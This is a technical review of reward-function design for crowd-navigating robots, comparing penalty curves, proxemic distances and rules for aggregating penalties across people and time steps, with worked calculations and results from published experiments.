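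Errors enter the reward when its formula uses the output of a tracker or predictor. In Liu and colleagues' method, a wrong forecast can penalize the robot for entering a place where nobody will be, or fail to penalize it for entering one where somebody will. Intrusion was 4.2% with the learned predictor and 1.7% with the true futures, which gives an idea of how much forecast errors matter. Xie and Dames' heading search takes its list of people from a tracker. If the tracker misses someone, the search leaves out that person's cone, and the robot can receive the full reward for heading straight at them. Xie and Dames name missed tracks, caused by people blocking the view of others, as one reason for their remaining failures.

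Sensor range can also affect which measure works better. Maddumage and colleagues limited the robot's sensor range in tests with 5 people. SARL kept its high success rate at every range with both the distance reward and the relative-velocity reward. LSTM-RL trained with the distance reward became much worse below 6 m, while the version trained with the relative-velocity reward declined much less. Range also limits how early any penalty can act. A scanner with a 0.6 m range detects a person approaching at 1.5 m/s only 0.4 s before contact.

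Delay has a similar effect. If the data are 0.2 s old, a person approaching at 1.5 m/s is 0.3 m closer than the robot's estimate, which is more than SARL's discomfort distance. Feng and colleagues encountered sensor delays when they ran their policies on a real Turtlebot2, a small wheeled robot. The Risk-Area and Danger-Zones policies finished all three layouts without a collision, while the distance-based policy collided once. Each policy ran only once per layout, which is too few runs to rank the rewards on real hardware.

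## Choosing the penalty curve: step, linear, exponential, Gaussian or hyperbolic

SARL's separation penalty grows by 0.005 for each centimetre of clearance lost inside the 0.2 m zone. Some other formulas keep the penalty small until the last few centimetres, while others make it large even at half a metre. A designer who measures clearance has to decide how large the penalty is at contact, where it starts, and how it grows in between.

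The slope of the curve determines how much the penalty falls when the agent passes one centimetre farther from a person. If passing at 0.11 m brings a higher return than passing at 0.10 m, training shifts the policy towards the wider pass, and a steeper curve makes the shift stronger. If the returns are equal, training favours neither pass. The height of the curve affects whether the agent goes near the person at all.

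### The five curves

Let d be the clearance, D the discomfort distance and P the size of the penalty just before contact.

- **Step:** −P whenever d is below D. The slope is zero everywhere except at the edge.
- **Linear:** −P × (1 − d/D) when d is below D. Every centimetre is worth the same.
- **Exponential:** −P × e^(−kd). Every extra centimetre removes the same fraction of the penalty that remains.
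- **Gaussian:** −P × e^(−d²/(2σ²)). The curve is almost flat near contact, steepest at d = σ, and then fades faster than the exponential.
- **Hyperbolic:** −b ÷ (d + ε). The penalty is roughly proportional to one over the distance, and the small number ε keeps it finite at contact.

SARL uses the linear curve with P = 0.1 and D = 0.2 m.

### One calibration, worked through

Two points are enough to fix each of the exponential, Gaussian and hyperbolic curves. One such pair is the values that Maddumage and colleagues used for zero relative speed, −0.25 at contact and −0.01 at 0.2 m.

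For the exponential curve, 0.25 × e^(−0.2k) must equal 0.01, so k = ln(25) ÷ 0.2 = 16.1 per metre. For the Gaussian curve, 0.2² ÷ (2σ²) must equal ln(25), so σ = 0.079 m. For the hyperbolic curve, b ÷ ε = 0.25 and b ÷ (0.2 + ε) = 0.01, so ε = 0.0083 m and b = 0.0021.

The table adds SARL's linear rule, a straight line through the same two points, and a step of 0.05, which is SARL's average penalty across the zone.

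| Curve | Just before contact | 0.05 m | 0.10 m | 0.15 m | 0.20 m | 0.30 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | −0.050 | −0.050 | −0.050 | −0.050 | 0 | 0 |
| SARL's linear rule | −0.100 | −0.075 | −0.050 | −0.025 | 0 | 0 |
| Line through both points | −0.250 | −0.190 | −0.130 | −0.070 | −0.010 | 0 |
| Exponential | −0.250 | −0.112 | −0.050 | −0.022 | −0.010 | −0.002 |
| Gaussian | −0.250 | −0.204 | −0.112 | −0.041 | −0.010 | −0.0002 |
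| Hyperbolic | −0.250 | −0.036 | −0.019 | −0.013 | −0.010 | −0.007 |

The last three curves agree at both calibration points, but at 0.05 m the Gaussian penalty is nearly six times the hyperbolic one. Two simple situations show how this difference affects behaviour. Both use SARL's goal reward and discount, with the goal 8 s away, so a one-second delay reduces the return by about 0.045.

In the first case, the robot has plenty of room and spends four steps beside a person. Each extra centimetre of clearance makes its route half a centimetre longer, which delays the goal reward and lowers its value by about 0.0002. The robot should therefore keep moving outwards until another centimetre reduces the total penalty over those four steps by less than 0.0002.

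In the second case, the robot can either go through a gap immediately, with 0.10 m of clearance for four steps, or wait for the path to clear. The last column gives the longest wait that still has a higher return than going immediately.

| Curve | Gain from 1 cm more, starting at 0.10 m | Clearance with plenty of room | Longest wait to avoid the squeeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 0 | 0.20 m | about 6 s |
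| SARL's linear rule | 0.005 | 0.20 m | about 6 s |
| Line through both points | 0.012 | 0.21 m | over 30 s |
| Exponential | 0.007 | 0.4 m | about 6 s |
| Gaussian | 0.017 | 0.3 m | over 30 s |
| Hyperbolic | 0.002 | 0.6 m | about 2 s |

When the robot has room to spare, its clearance depends on the penalty at the far end of the curve, because even a very small penalty outweighs a detour of a few centimetres. In a tight gap, its behaviour depends on the middle of the curve. The hyperbolic curve therefore makes the robot keep the furthest away in open space but also makes it the most likely to squeeze through a gap. With the Gaussian curve, the penalty for four time steps at 0.10 m is about as large as the reward for reaching the goal, so the robot would wait until the episode ran out. The step penalty is the same at 0.01 m as at 0.19 m, so only the risk of a collision would make the robot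 less likely to squeeze through at the smaller distance.

The curves also differ in the last centimetre before contact. Increasing the separation from 0 to 0.01 m reduces the penalty by 0.136 under the hyperbolic curve, 0.037 under the exponential and only 0.002 under the Gaussian. The Gaussian's flat top is less dangerous than it looks, because a robot that collides also loses its goal reward, whatever the shape of the separation penalty.

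### Cut-offs, tails and clipping

The clearances of 0.3 m, 0.4 m and 0.6 m above assume that the penalty curves have no cut-off. If the program sets the penalty to zero beyond 0.2 m, all six robots keep a clearance of about 0.2 m, since they gain nothing from a larger one. The cut-off turns the discomfort distance into a target. CADRL's agents behaved similarly, with an average minimum separation of 0.199 m.

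An infinite tail avoids the hard edge and gives an earlier signal, but it can penalize the robot for being near people who pose no problem. At 2 m, the hyperbolic penalty is still 0.001 per step. A robot that crosses the scene in 40 steps with somebody always 2 m away loses 0.04, nearly as much as for a one-second delay, so the tail penalizes time spent anywhere near people. The exponential and Gaussian penalties at 2 m are too small to matter, so a cut-off matters mainly for the hyperbolic curve.

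Cutting a curve off at a nonzero value leaves a jump, here of 0.01. Maddumage and colleagues remove this jump by adding 0.01 to the whole curve. A designer could instead keep the jump as a small fixed penalty for entering the zone.

The exponential and hyperbolic formulas can give unsuitable values when clearance is negative. This happens because simulated people and robots are discs, which can overlap before the program registers a collision. At an overlap of 0.1 m, the exponential above gives −1.25, five times the collision penalty. The hyperbolic formula is undefined at an overlap of 8.3 mm, and at deeper overlaps its sign flips, so the robot earns a reward for overlapping a person. Testing for collisions first, or treating negative clearance as zero, prevents both errors. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026) limits the range of a term in its exponential penalty to prevent numerical overflow.

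Clipping also has a drawback, because the curve is flat wherever the limit applies. Maddumage and colleagues' penalty, for example, acts like a step over the last 0.77 m of the head-on approach in the previous section.

### How far out the penalty should start

The usual reference for comfortable distances is proxemics, the study of how people use the space around them. The anthropologist Edward T. Hall, who coined the word in 1963, described four zones. The intimate zone, for embracing or whispering, extends to about 0.46 m. The personal zone, for friends and family, extends to 1.2 m, and the social zone, for acquaintances, to 3.7 m. The public zone, for speaking to an audience, lies beyond that. Hall did not intend these figures as strict limits, and they vary with culture. The distance people prefer to keep from strangers averages less than 0.9 m in Argentina and Peru and more than 1.2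 m in Romania and Saudi Arabia.

SARL's discomfort distance of 0.2 m is deep inside the intimate zone, partly because it also serves as a training signal. Crowd density is another constraint. In a common test, 20 people share a 12 m square, which has an area of 144 m². If the robot and each person have a radius of 0.3 m, and overlaps are ignored, discomfort zones of 0.2 m penalise the robot's centre across 40 m². For zones of 0.46 m the area is 71 m², and for zones of 1.2 m it is about 204 m², which is more than the whole room. A robot with a 1.2 m zone would incur the penalty almost everywhere, so the penalty would do little to distinguish a good route from a bad one.

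Hall's zones also describe people who are interacting, not people who walk past each other. Neggers, Cuijpers and colleagues (2022) measured comfort during passing in *The effect of robot speed on comfortable passing distances*. Thirty-two people walked down a corridor while Pepper, a humanoid robot, drove past them at 0.35 m/s. The distance between centres ranged from 0.5 m to 1.3 m, and participants rated their comfort from 1 to 7 after each pass. The average rating rose from 4.1 at 0.5 m to about 6.6 at 1.1 m, with no significant change between neighbouring distances from 0.9 m upwards.

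The team fitted the ratings with an inverted Gaussian,

comfort = 1 + 5.71 × (1 − e^(−c²/(2σ²))),

where c is the distance between centres. They rejected a quadratic curve because it would make comfort fall again at large distances, and an exponential because it gave negative ratings at small ones. The width σ was 0.44 m when the robot came closer from trial to trial and about 0.34 m when it moved further away, so people's tolerance depended on what they had just experienced. A rating of 6 corresponds to 0.8 m between centres, or about 0.36 m of clearance. In a second experiment with an industrial robot, comfort was lower at higher speeds and when the robot overtook people.

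This is good evidence that 0.2 m is too short for comfort, though not absurdly so. At that clearance, the fitted rating is about 5.2 out of 7, and discomfort, measured as the shortfall from the top of the curve, is still roughly half of what the fit implies at contact. SARL's penalty has already fallen to zero by then.

The fit can also guide the choice of curve, but only if the designer uses the right distance. Neggers and colleagues' Gaussian peaks at zero distance between centres. Bodies touch when their centres are about 0.44 m apart, so the flat top covers distances that cannot occur. At possible distances, discomfort falls most steeply near contact and then levels off, much as an exponential does. A Gaussian in clearance, like the one in the worked table, puts the flat top just outside the person's body, where the measured curve is steep.

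*Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling* (Soualhi, Saraydaryan and Matignon, 2026) surrounds each person with a sum of four Gaussians, one for each of Hall's zones, to avoid choosing a single distance.

### Different zones for different people

Kästner, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Enhancing Navigational Safety in Crowded Environments using Semantic-Deep-Reinforcement-Learning-based Navigation*, varied the zone by type of person. Its radius was 1 m for adults, 1.2 m for children and 1.5 m for older adults. Inside a zone of radius r, at distance d from the person, the penalty was

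−0.08 × e^(1 − d/r),

in a reward that paid 2 for reaching the goal and −4 for a collision. The formula is exponential but behaves more like a step. The penalty jumps to 0.08 at the edge of the zone and has risen only to 0.13 at half the radius.

A second version used a penalty that rose linearly from zero at the edge of a zone to 0.15 at contact. The zone was a full circle around someone standing still. At higher walking speeds it narrowed towards a 30° wedge, and each additional 1 m/s lengthened it by 1.5 m. An adult walking at 0.6 m/s, the average in the simulation, had a zone 1.9 m long and about 124° wide.

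| Policy | Success | Collision | Time | Distance to adults | To children | To older adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No zones | 70.8% | 26.3% | 17.5 s | 1.49 m | 1.58 m | 1.53 m |
| Fixed zones, exponential | 88.0% | 8.3% | 19.1 s | 1.70 m | 1.87 m | 2.01 m |
| Speed-dependent zones, linear | 93.8% | 6.3% | 22.3 s | 1.66 m | 1.88 m | 1.97 m |

Collisions fell by a large amount, but better information could account for much of the improvement. The policy without zones received only a laser scan, while the other two also received each person's position, type and zone size. The distances are more convincing evidence. With fixed zones, the robot kept 0.21 m further from adults, 0.29 m further from children and 0.48 m further from older adults, in the same order as the zone radii, though the older adults were easier to give room to because they walked at only 0.1 m/s. Comparing the two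 zone policies doesn't show whether an exponential or a linear penalty is better, because the shape of the zone also changed.

Later work keeps this idea but uses simpler curves. *Hybrid Motion Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Robot Navigation* (Kolomeytsev and Golembiovsky, 2025) uses a linear penalty in a simulated city and gives each type of person or object its own discomfort distance, slope and collision penalty. The formula applies only to the nearest person or object, so a wall 0.3 m away can cancel the penalty for a child 0.4 m away, even if the child's zone is much wider. *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* distinguishes only between people and objects, with a penalty of 0.5 for hitting a person and 0.05 for hitting an object.

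### Experiments with exponential, Gaussian and hyperbolic penalties

Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Obstacle Avoidance for Robot Movement in Warehouse Environments*, kept the learning method fixed and changed the reward. Their baseline penalized the robot only at short range. The new reward added a half-ellipse in front of each person, reaching 1.2 m ahead and 0.7 m to the side, with the penalty

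−0.02 × (e^(0.7 − w) − 1),

where w is the robot's distance from the person, rescaled so that it equals 0.7 m everywhere on the edge. Subtracting 1 brings the penalty to exactly zero there. It never exceeds about 0.02, a fifth of SARL's maximum.

In 500 tests with six people, the closest gap rose from 0.14 m to 0.64 m. The average time rose only from 10.82 s to 10.96 s, and the success rate stayed at 99%. This large effect from a weak penalty fits the calculation for a robot with plenty of room, in which the curve's reach matters more than its height. Li and colleagues changed the reach and the shape together, so their result does not show that an exponential is better than a straight line.

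Kim, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Transformable Gaussian Reward Function for Socially-Aware Navigation with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a single formula that could replace several. They divide a normal curve by its own peak and multiply it by a weight w, which gives

w × e^(−(x − μ)²/(2σ²)).

The weight alone sets the height of the curve, while μ sets the position of the peak and σ sets the width. With a cut-off, a very large σ flattens the curve into a step, and a very small σ narrows it to a spike. For the separation penalty, Kim and colleagues used a height of 0.25, a peak at zero distance, σ = 0.2 m and a cut-off at 0.5 m, where the penalty has fallen to 0.011. This curve is almost the same as the worked Gaussian above, but two and a half times as wide.

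They compared it with Liu and colleagues' reward in crowds of 20 people who ignored the robot. The people moved according to either ORCA or the social force model, which treats walkers as particles attracted to their goals and repelled by their neighbours. The table gives mean success rates over several training runs.

| Policy | ORCA: earlier reward | ORCA: Gaussian | Social force: earlier reward | Social force: Gaussian |
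|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, no prediction | 35.5% | 30.5% | 29.8% | 48.6% |
| Attention network, no prediction | 59.6% | 59.4% | 12.1% | 77.4% |
| Attention, constant-velocity prediction | 65.0% | 87.9% | 92.2% | 95.3% |
| Attention, learned prediction | 77.1% | 94.1% | 91.6% | 92.9% |
| Attention, true future positions | 5.5% | 84.9% | not tested | not tested |

The gains are large in some rows and absent in others. Besides the curve, Kim and colleagues changed other reward values that Liu and colleagues had published. They halved the collision penalty, and with it the penalties for predicted positions, and lowered the progress reward from 2 to 1.5 per metre.

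The cut-off may also matter more than the Gaussian, because the robot earns no progress reward inside the danger zone. At 1 m/s and 0.25 s per step, it loses 0.375 per step, more than the Gaussian penalty at its peak.

In the last row, a policy that knew everyone's true future positions succeeded in only 5.5% of episodes with the earlier reward, whereas Liu and colleagues reported 90% for theirs. The baseline runs therefore probably failed to train properly. The results suggest that policies train more reliably with the new reward in this setting, but they are weak evidence for the Gaussian shape.

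The hyperbolic curve has its clearest recent use on a robot arm. Haque, Sutjipto and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-aware Skill Adaptation for Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Environments*, train an arm to adjust a movement that a person has demonstrated, so that it still works when objects and obstacles move. At each step, the program samples points on the tool at the end of the arm and adds up

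−β ÷ (d + ε)

for every point closer to an obstacle than a set safety margin. Haque and colleagues chose this form because it rises quickly near contact and so gives a stronger signal there than a linear penalty.

They trained the system with and without its distance-based rewards and tested each version 100 times per task. When the task was pushing a moving cube, the rewards raised success from 79% to 89% and cut collisions from 12% to 5%. When it was lifting a bar from a conveyor belt, success rose from 90% to 98% and collisions fell from 7% to 1%. In ten trials per version on a real arm, the success rate was 90% with the rewards and 60% without them. The distance-based rewards also included a bonus for moving in the direction that increases clearance fastest, and no version used a linear penalty. The experiment therefore supports rewarding clearance but doesn't test the claim about the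 curve.

That claim may also transfer poorly to crowds. In the worked calibration, the hyperbolic curve is steeper than SARL's line only within 0.056 m of contact. The arm often works at clearances of a few centimetres, where this steepness matters. A robot crossing a crowd at 1 m/s moves 0.25 m between decisions, so it can pass through that range without receiving a reward there.

### Discomfort learned from people's ratings

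All these formulas assume that the designer knows how discomfort depends on distance. In *SocNavGym*, a simulator for training social robots, Kapoor, Swamy and colleagues (2023) propose learning this from people instead. They argue that a penalty that depends only on position, such as a linear one, is adequate for avoiding collisions but not for social behaviour. It penalizes an approach from behind as much as one from the front, and it ignores whether two people are talking to each other.

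SocNavGym offers a choice of two rewards. One uses the usual linear penalty, with a default discomfort distance of 0.6 m. The other uses SNGNN-v2, a neural network trained on people's ratings of social scenes, which scores each moment from 0 for extreme disturbance to 1 for none. The penalty is the score minus 1, multiplied by a scaling factor.

Maps of the two functions around the same group of people show similar, roughly circular shapes, but the learned function is clearly non-linear in distance. Its value also depends on whether a robot is moving towards people who stand still, people are moving towards a robot that stands still, or people are moving towards each other. A single curve based only on clearance cannot reproduce these differences.

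Kapoor and colleagues trained one policy with each reward in three kinds of room and tested each policy for 100 episodes. The first room held one person and a plant. The other two held seven people, a table and a laptop. In the third room, groups could form and break up during an episode.

| Room | Reward | Collisions | Timeouts | Time outside 0.45 m of anyone | Closest distance to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
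| 1 | linear | 9% | 10% | 97.9% | 2.56 m |
| 1 | learned | 6% | 26% | 99.6% | 2.53 m |
| 2 | linear | 2% | 50% | 99.7% | 1.46 m |
| 2 | learned | 12% | 8% | 97.3% | 1.92 m |
| 3 | linear | 13% | 53% | 99.8% | 1.38 m |
| 3 | learned | 1% | 4% | 98.9% | 1.74 m |

The results only partly support Kapoor and colleagues' conclusion that the learned reward gives better social compliance. The learned reward kept the robot further from people in the two busier rooms and nearly eliminated timeouts there, but it produced six times as many collisions in the second room and slightly more time in personal space in both. It also caused more timeouts in the first room. It did best on the SNGNN-v2 discomfort score, as expected, since training had optimized that score.

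The timeouts may be due more to how the linear reward combines its terms than to the shape of its penalty curve. Under the linear reward, as under several described earlier, the robot earns nothing for progress while it is inside the discomfort zone. The learned penalty is instead added to the progress reward at every step, so the robot always has a reason to keep moving. Testing a linear penalty added in the same way would have shown how much of the difference came from people's ratings.

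## Combining the penalty over many people and many steps

A penalty curve turns one clearance into one penalty. In a crowd, the robot has several clearances at every step, and the reward function must combine them into a single reward. The return then adds up the rewards from all the steps. Both operations affect what the robot learns, even if the curve stays the same.

### Four rules for the same five people

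Suppose the five people nearest a robot are at clearances of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.30 and 1.00 m. Give each person a cost that rises in a straight line from 0 at 0.2 m to 1 at contact. The costs are 0.75, 0.5, 0.25, 0 and 0, and their total, C, is 1.5. Multiplying by 0.1 puts them on the scale of SARL's printed penalty. A designer could then charge the robot in any of these ways:

- closest person only: 0.1 × the largest cost;
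- plain sum: 0.1 × C;
- flat charge: 0.1 if the robot is in anyone's zone, however many zones it has entered;
- squashed sum: 0.1 × (1 − e^(−C)), which rises with C but never passes 0.1.

The table compares this scene with one containing only the nearest person. The last two columns show how much the penalty in the five-person scene falls if one person is a centimetre further away.

| Rule | Nearest person alone | All five people | 1 cm more from the nearest | 1 cm more from the second nearest |
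|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest person only | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.005 | 0 |
| Plain sum | 0.075 | 0.150 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Flat charge | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0 | 0 |
| Squashed sum | 0.053 | 0.078 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

SARL penalizes the robot only for its distance to the closest person, and this is still common. *A New Trajectory-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Comprehensive Crowd Navigation Performance* (2025) keeps SARL's values, and *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* uses the smallest clearance to any person. Shen and colleagues do the same, although their robot is meant for dense crowds. Under this rule, a person could move from 0.10 m to 0.06 m from the robot without changing the reward, as long as someone else is closer.

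Penalizing only the closest person does have one advantage in a narrow gap. Suppose the robot squeezes between two people and has 0.15 m of free space to divide between its two sides. The penalty is then smallest in the middle of the gap. Summing linear penalties for both people would give 0.125 everywhere in the gap, even 0.01 m from one person, because each centimetre gained on one side is lost on the other.

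Whether a sum has this fault depends on the shape of the penalty curve. With the exponential from the previous section, the two penalties add up to 0.15 in the middle and 0.24 at 0.01 m from one person, so the robot is better off staying in the middle. With the Gaussian, they add up to 0.32 in the middle and 0.30 off to one side. Because the Gaussian is flat near its peak, brushing past one person incurs a slightly smaller total penalty than passing both at a moderate distance.

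*Hyp2Nav* (D'Amely di Melendugno, Flaborea and colleagues, 2024) adds up the penalties for everyone closer than 0.2 m. Each person's penalty is 0.2 minus their distance in metres. In the five-person scene the total is 0.15 + 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.30 per step, while reaching the goal adds 0.25 to the reward and a collision subtracts 0.25. One step in such a crowd is therefore penalised more than a collision, which would end the episode and prevent further penalties. *Stranger Danger! Identifying and Avoiding Unpredictable Pedestrians in RL-based Social Robot Navigation* (2024) sums both the collision and separation penalties over people. It also adds a metre to the 0.2 m discomfort distance for each unit of a person's unpredictability score, so the total depends on how unpredictable the nearby people are as well as how many there are.

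*EmoBipedNav* (Zhu, Raju and colleagues, 2025) uses the flat penalty for Digit, a two-legged robot. Digit loses 0.1 on any walking step that takes it into one or more discomfort zones. The zones extend 0.2 m from people who look happy, 0.35 m from neutral ones and 0.5 m from those who look angry, sad, fearful or surprised. Zhu and colleagues chose a flat penalty to avoid teaching an overcautious policy, and the reward values support their reasoning. An 8 m crossing earns at most 2.9 before discounting, so 29 steps inside a zone would cancel it. If Digit were penalized separately for three people, ten steps would be enough. The drawback is that, once inside one zone, Digit can enter others without further penalty.

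A squashed sum counts everyone but stays bounded. Hong, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Beyond the Next Step*, use a similar method to score candidate movements during training. They add up a Gaussian penalty for each pedestrian, with half weight for members of the robot's own group, divide by 15 and limit the result to between 0 and 1. The fixed divisor keeps the score in range but makes it weak when there are few people. One person whose centre is 1 m away contributes about 0.05, while progress towards the goal can contribute up to 1.

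The exponential version responds more strongly to the first person, but its slope is multiplied by e^(−C), so it shrinks as costs build up. In the scene above, an extra centimetre of distance already reduces the penalty by less than a quarter as much as it would under the plain sum. If all five people were at 0.05 m, the reduction would be about a fortieth as large, and the robot would gain almost nothing by moving away from any one of them.

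### What happens when the crowd thickens

If people are spread evenly, the expected number inside a zone is the crowd's density times the zone's area. A plain sum of the penalties therefore grows in proportion to density, while the reward for reaching the goal stays the same.

In this example, a robot takes 10 s to cross a 12 m square in which each person has a discomfort zone of 1.2 m. People stand at random, all radii are 0.3 m, and the robot neither avoids anyone nor collides. The designer sets the weight of each rule so that a crossing among 20 people lowers the return by 0.10. The table shows how much the same crossing lowers the return among 144 people, or one per square metre.

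| Rule | 20 people | 144 people |
|---|---|---|
| Closest person only | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Plain sum | 0.10 | 0.72 |
| Flat charge | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Squashed sum | 0.10 | 0.29 |

With SARL's discount, a goal reward of 1 shrinks to 0.35 after 10 s. Under the plain sum, the penalty for the crossing is twice that, so a robot that stays outside the crowd gets a higher return. A real policy would avoid some of these encounters, but in a packed room it could not avoid most of them. Under the other three rules, crossing to reach the goal still gives the higher return.

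A capped penalty no longer distinguishes one route from another when it is close to its cap. Under the flat penalty, the robot is in somebody's zone 72% of the time in the sparse crowd and almost all the time in the dense one, where the penalty effectively applies to every second spent in the room.

The width of the zone matters as much as the rule for combining penalties. With SARL's 0.2 m zone, the robot is seldom close to two people at once, and the same calculation gives 0.57 for the closest person and 0.72 for the sum. This may be why the plain sum in *Hyp2Nav* did little visible harm when the crowd doubled. D'Amely di Melendugno and colleagues trained their robot among 10 people. It succeeded in 99.3% of circle crossings with 10 people and 94.6% of episodes with 20. The success rate of an earlier method with the same form of reward fell from 96.8% to 93.2%.

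### Scaling the sum by the number of neighbours

A designer can also keep the sum and shrink it as the crowd closes in. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* tests this idea in a method called PSS-Social, which a team at Purdue University developed for crowds of more than one person per square metre. It has two zones, named after Hall's intimate and personal distances. Let d be the distance between the centres of the robot and a person, and let the zones end at d_I and d_P. Each person adds

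k × e^((d_I − d)/σ) if d is below d_I,

κ × (d_P − d) if d is between d_I and d_P,

where k, σ and κ are positive constants. The penalty thus rises gently through the personal zone and steeply in the intimate one.

The program sums each type of penalty over all the people, gives each sum its own weight, and multiplies the result by a factor η, which falls as the number of people within a set radius of the robot rises. The reward includes this scaled penalty in potential-based form, as the change from one step to the next.

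How fast η falls as the number of neighbours grows strongly affects the penalty. If η were one divided by the number of neighbours, the sum would become an average. A robot with one person dangerously close and three others at harmless distances inside the radius would then receive a quarter of the penalty it would receive for the dangerously close person alone. This scaling stops the penalty from overwhelming the goal reward, but it can also reduce the penalty for a near miss when other people are nearby.

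The team trained its policies in a 3 m by 3 m arena with 11 to 16 people, drawing a new number for each episode, and tested them with up to 21. With 21 people, the arena has 2.33 people per square metre, nearly 17 times the density of 20 people in a 12 m by 12 m square. Each episode lasted at most 100 steps. A robot could still reach its goal after bumping into people, but such episodes do not count as safe successes. The table gives the percentage of episodes that were safe successes, with the mean and standard deviation taken across five seeds of 100 episodes each.

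| Version | 11 people | 15 people | 17 people | 19 people | 21 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shaping | 95.8 ± 1.5 | 95.6 ± 1.7 | 92.6 ± 3.0 | 88.0 ± 4.1 | 79.6 ± 6.7 |
| Shaping without scaling | 97.8 ± 1.6 | 93.2 ± 3.0 | 91.6 ± 2.7 | 90.8 ± 3.2 | 80.4 ± 7.4 |
| Shaping with scaling | 96.2 ± 2.2 | 94.8 ± 2.9 | 94.0 ± 2.5 | 93.6 ± 2.4 | 86.4 ± 2.5 |
| With scaling, no neighbour cap | 96.2 ± 2.2 | 94.8 ± 2.9 | 25.4 ± 20.8 | 5.6 ± 3.4 | 2.0 ± 1.6 |
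| With scaling, no distance sorting | 39.0 ± 5.4 | 27.0 ± 5.8 | 24.4 ± 2.9 | 19.2 ± 6.3 | 14.8 ± 2.5 |
| SARL, retrained | 47.0 ± 4.3 | 34.0 ± 3.7 | 28.0 ± 4.4 | 16.6 ± 7.2 | 9.8 ± 7.0 |
| ORCA | 95.2 ± 3.0 | 92.8 ± 2.4 | 87.8 ± 3.3 | 83.6 ± 3.9 | 74.8 ± 4.7 |

Within the training range, the first three versions are never more than 2.4 points apart, and the robot with no shaping does as well as the others. The differences appear in denser crowds. At 21 people, unscaled shaping adds less than a point to the unshaped result, and scaling adds another six. This fits the argument about sums, since the unscaled penalty is largest in dense crowds, where it stops helping.

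The gains are not large compared with the variation across seeds. At 21 people, scaled shaping leads no shaping by 6.8 points, with a standard error of about 3.2 over five seeds. It leads unscaled shaping by 6.0 points, with a standard error of 3.5. At 19 people, the lead over no shaping is clearer, at 5.6 points with a standard error of 2.1. The team describes the advantage over no shaping as statistically significant from 17 people to 21, but the result at 17 does not support this, because the lead there is only 1.4 points with a standard error of 1.7.

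The spread also may not include differences between training runs. The paper describes the five seeds as part of the evaluation, and ORCA, which involves no training, varies by 4.7 points across them at 21 people. Chance alone would produce a spread of about 4 points in batches of 100 episodes with an 80% success rate. If each version is a single trained policy, retraining could change the ranking.

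Scaled and unscaled shaping differ only in η, so comparing them isolates its effect. The comparison with no shaping is harder to interpret because PSS-Social's potential also contains the distance to the goal, which gives the shaped robots extra guidance towards the goal along with the penalty for closeness.

The network's input mattered far more than the reward. The input has a fixed number of slots for people, which the program fills from nearest to farthest. Without this sorting, a slot can hold a nearby person at one step and a distant one at the next, and safe success was only 39% even with 11 people.

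The neighbour cap limits how many slots the program fills, and the remaining slots hold a constant that stands for "far away". Removing the cap made no difference up to 15 people, but safe success then fell to 25.4% at 17 people and 2.0% at 21. This is probably because inputs are rescaled by their running averages. A slot that has always held the constant has almost no variation, so the first real person to appear in it produces an extreme value. At 21 people, the cap raised safe success by 84 points and the shaping raised it by about 7.

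SARL's 9.8% is striking because the method had earlier crossed crowds almost without failure. But those crowds were about a tenth as dense as the thinnest one here, and the Purdue team replaced SARL's original learning algorithm with the one it used for all its learned policies. The result is therefore little evidence about SARL's reward, though it does show that a method that does well in a thin crowd may do badly in a packed one.

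### Adding up risk over time

The return adds up penalties over steps, much as a plain sum adds them up over people, and this sets the trade-off between closeness and duration. Under SARL's printed formula, one step at 0.10 m gives a penalty of 0.05, while eight steps at 0.15 m give a total of 0.20, so the robot does better by passing quickly at the smaller distance. If only the largest penalty in the episode counted, the slow pass would be better, with a penalty of 0.025 compared with 0.05 for the quick one.

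Summing the penalty over time also favors speed. A robot that stays 0.10 m from a person along a 1 m stretch accumulates a penalty of 0.40 at 0.5 m/s and 0.20 at 1 m/s. People may disagree that the faster pass is half as bad, since Neggers and colleagues found that comfort fell as an industrial robot went faster.

The total also depends on the length of a step, unless the formula corrects for it. *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* keeps the step-length factor from SARL's code, so the total depends on how many seconds the agent spends too close to people. Shen and colleagues leave the factor out. With steps of 0.1 s instead of 0.25 s, their reward would penalize the same close pass two and a half times as much.

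Penalizing only the worst moment removes these effects but creates a different problem. After one pass at 0.05 m, the robot can spend the rest of the episode at that distance from people without further penalty. The reward at each step also depends on earlier steps, so the program must record the worst risk so far. It can apply the penalty at the end of the episode, which makes it harder for the robot to learn which action caused the penalty. Or it can penalize any increase over the worst risk so far at each step, provided that the robot's state includes that number.

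Huck, Kaiser and colleagues (2023) used both rules in *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing*, but with the opposite aim of rewarding risk. Their learning agent was a simulated factory worker whose task was to make a mobile robot collide with it, so that engineers could find flaws in the robot's controller. At each step while the robot was moving, the agent received a reward of e^(−distance), which is always less than 1. For a collision it received between 100 and 200, depending on the speeds, and a collision that exposed a safety flaw ended the episode.

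With accumulated rewards, the worker often learned to stop the robot repeatedly instead of colliding with it. It walked in front of the robot until the laser scanner triggered an emergency stop, stepped aside so that the robot would start again, and repeated this until time ran out. The rewards for many moderate risks added up to more than the reward for one severe risk, even with the large bonus for a collision. Ending episodes in which the worker stayed too long in the scanner's field reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

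Huck and colleagues then rewarded the worker only once, at the end, for the highest risk it had created, and found no further cases of this behaviour. They tested three starting positions with three scanner settings. By the paper's count, the worker caused more collisions than random movement in 24 of 27 comparisons, against 19 when rewards were accumulated. Computing time fell by 19% to 61%. The two rules were about equally good at finding different types of collision.

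This is good evidence that the choice of rule changes what an agent learns, but it does not show that a navigation robot should be penalized only for its worst moment. When risk reduces the robot's reward instead of increasing it, the robot gains nothing by repeating the risk, and adding up the penalty over time encourages it to hurry. The study also covered only one robot controller, and Huck and colleagues do not claim that the findings hold generally.

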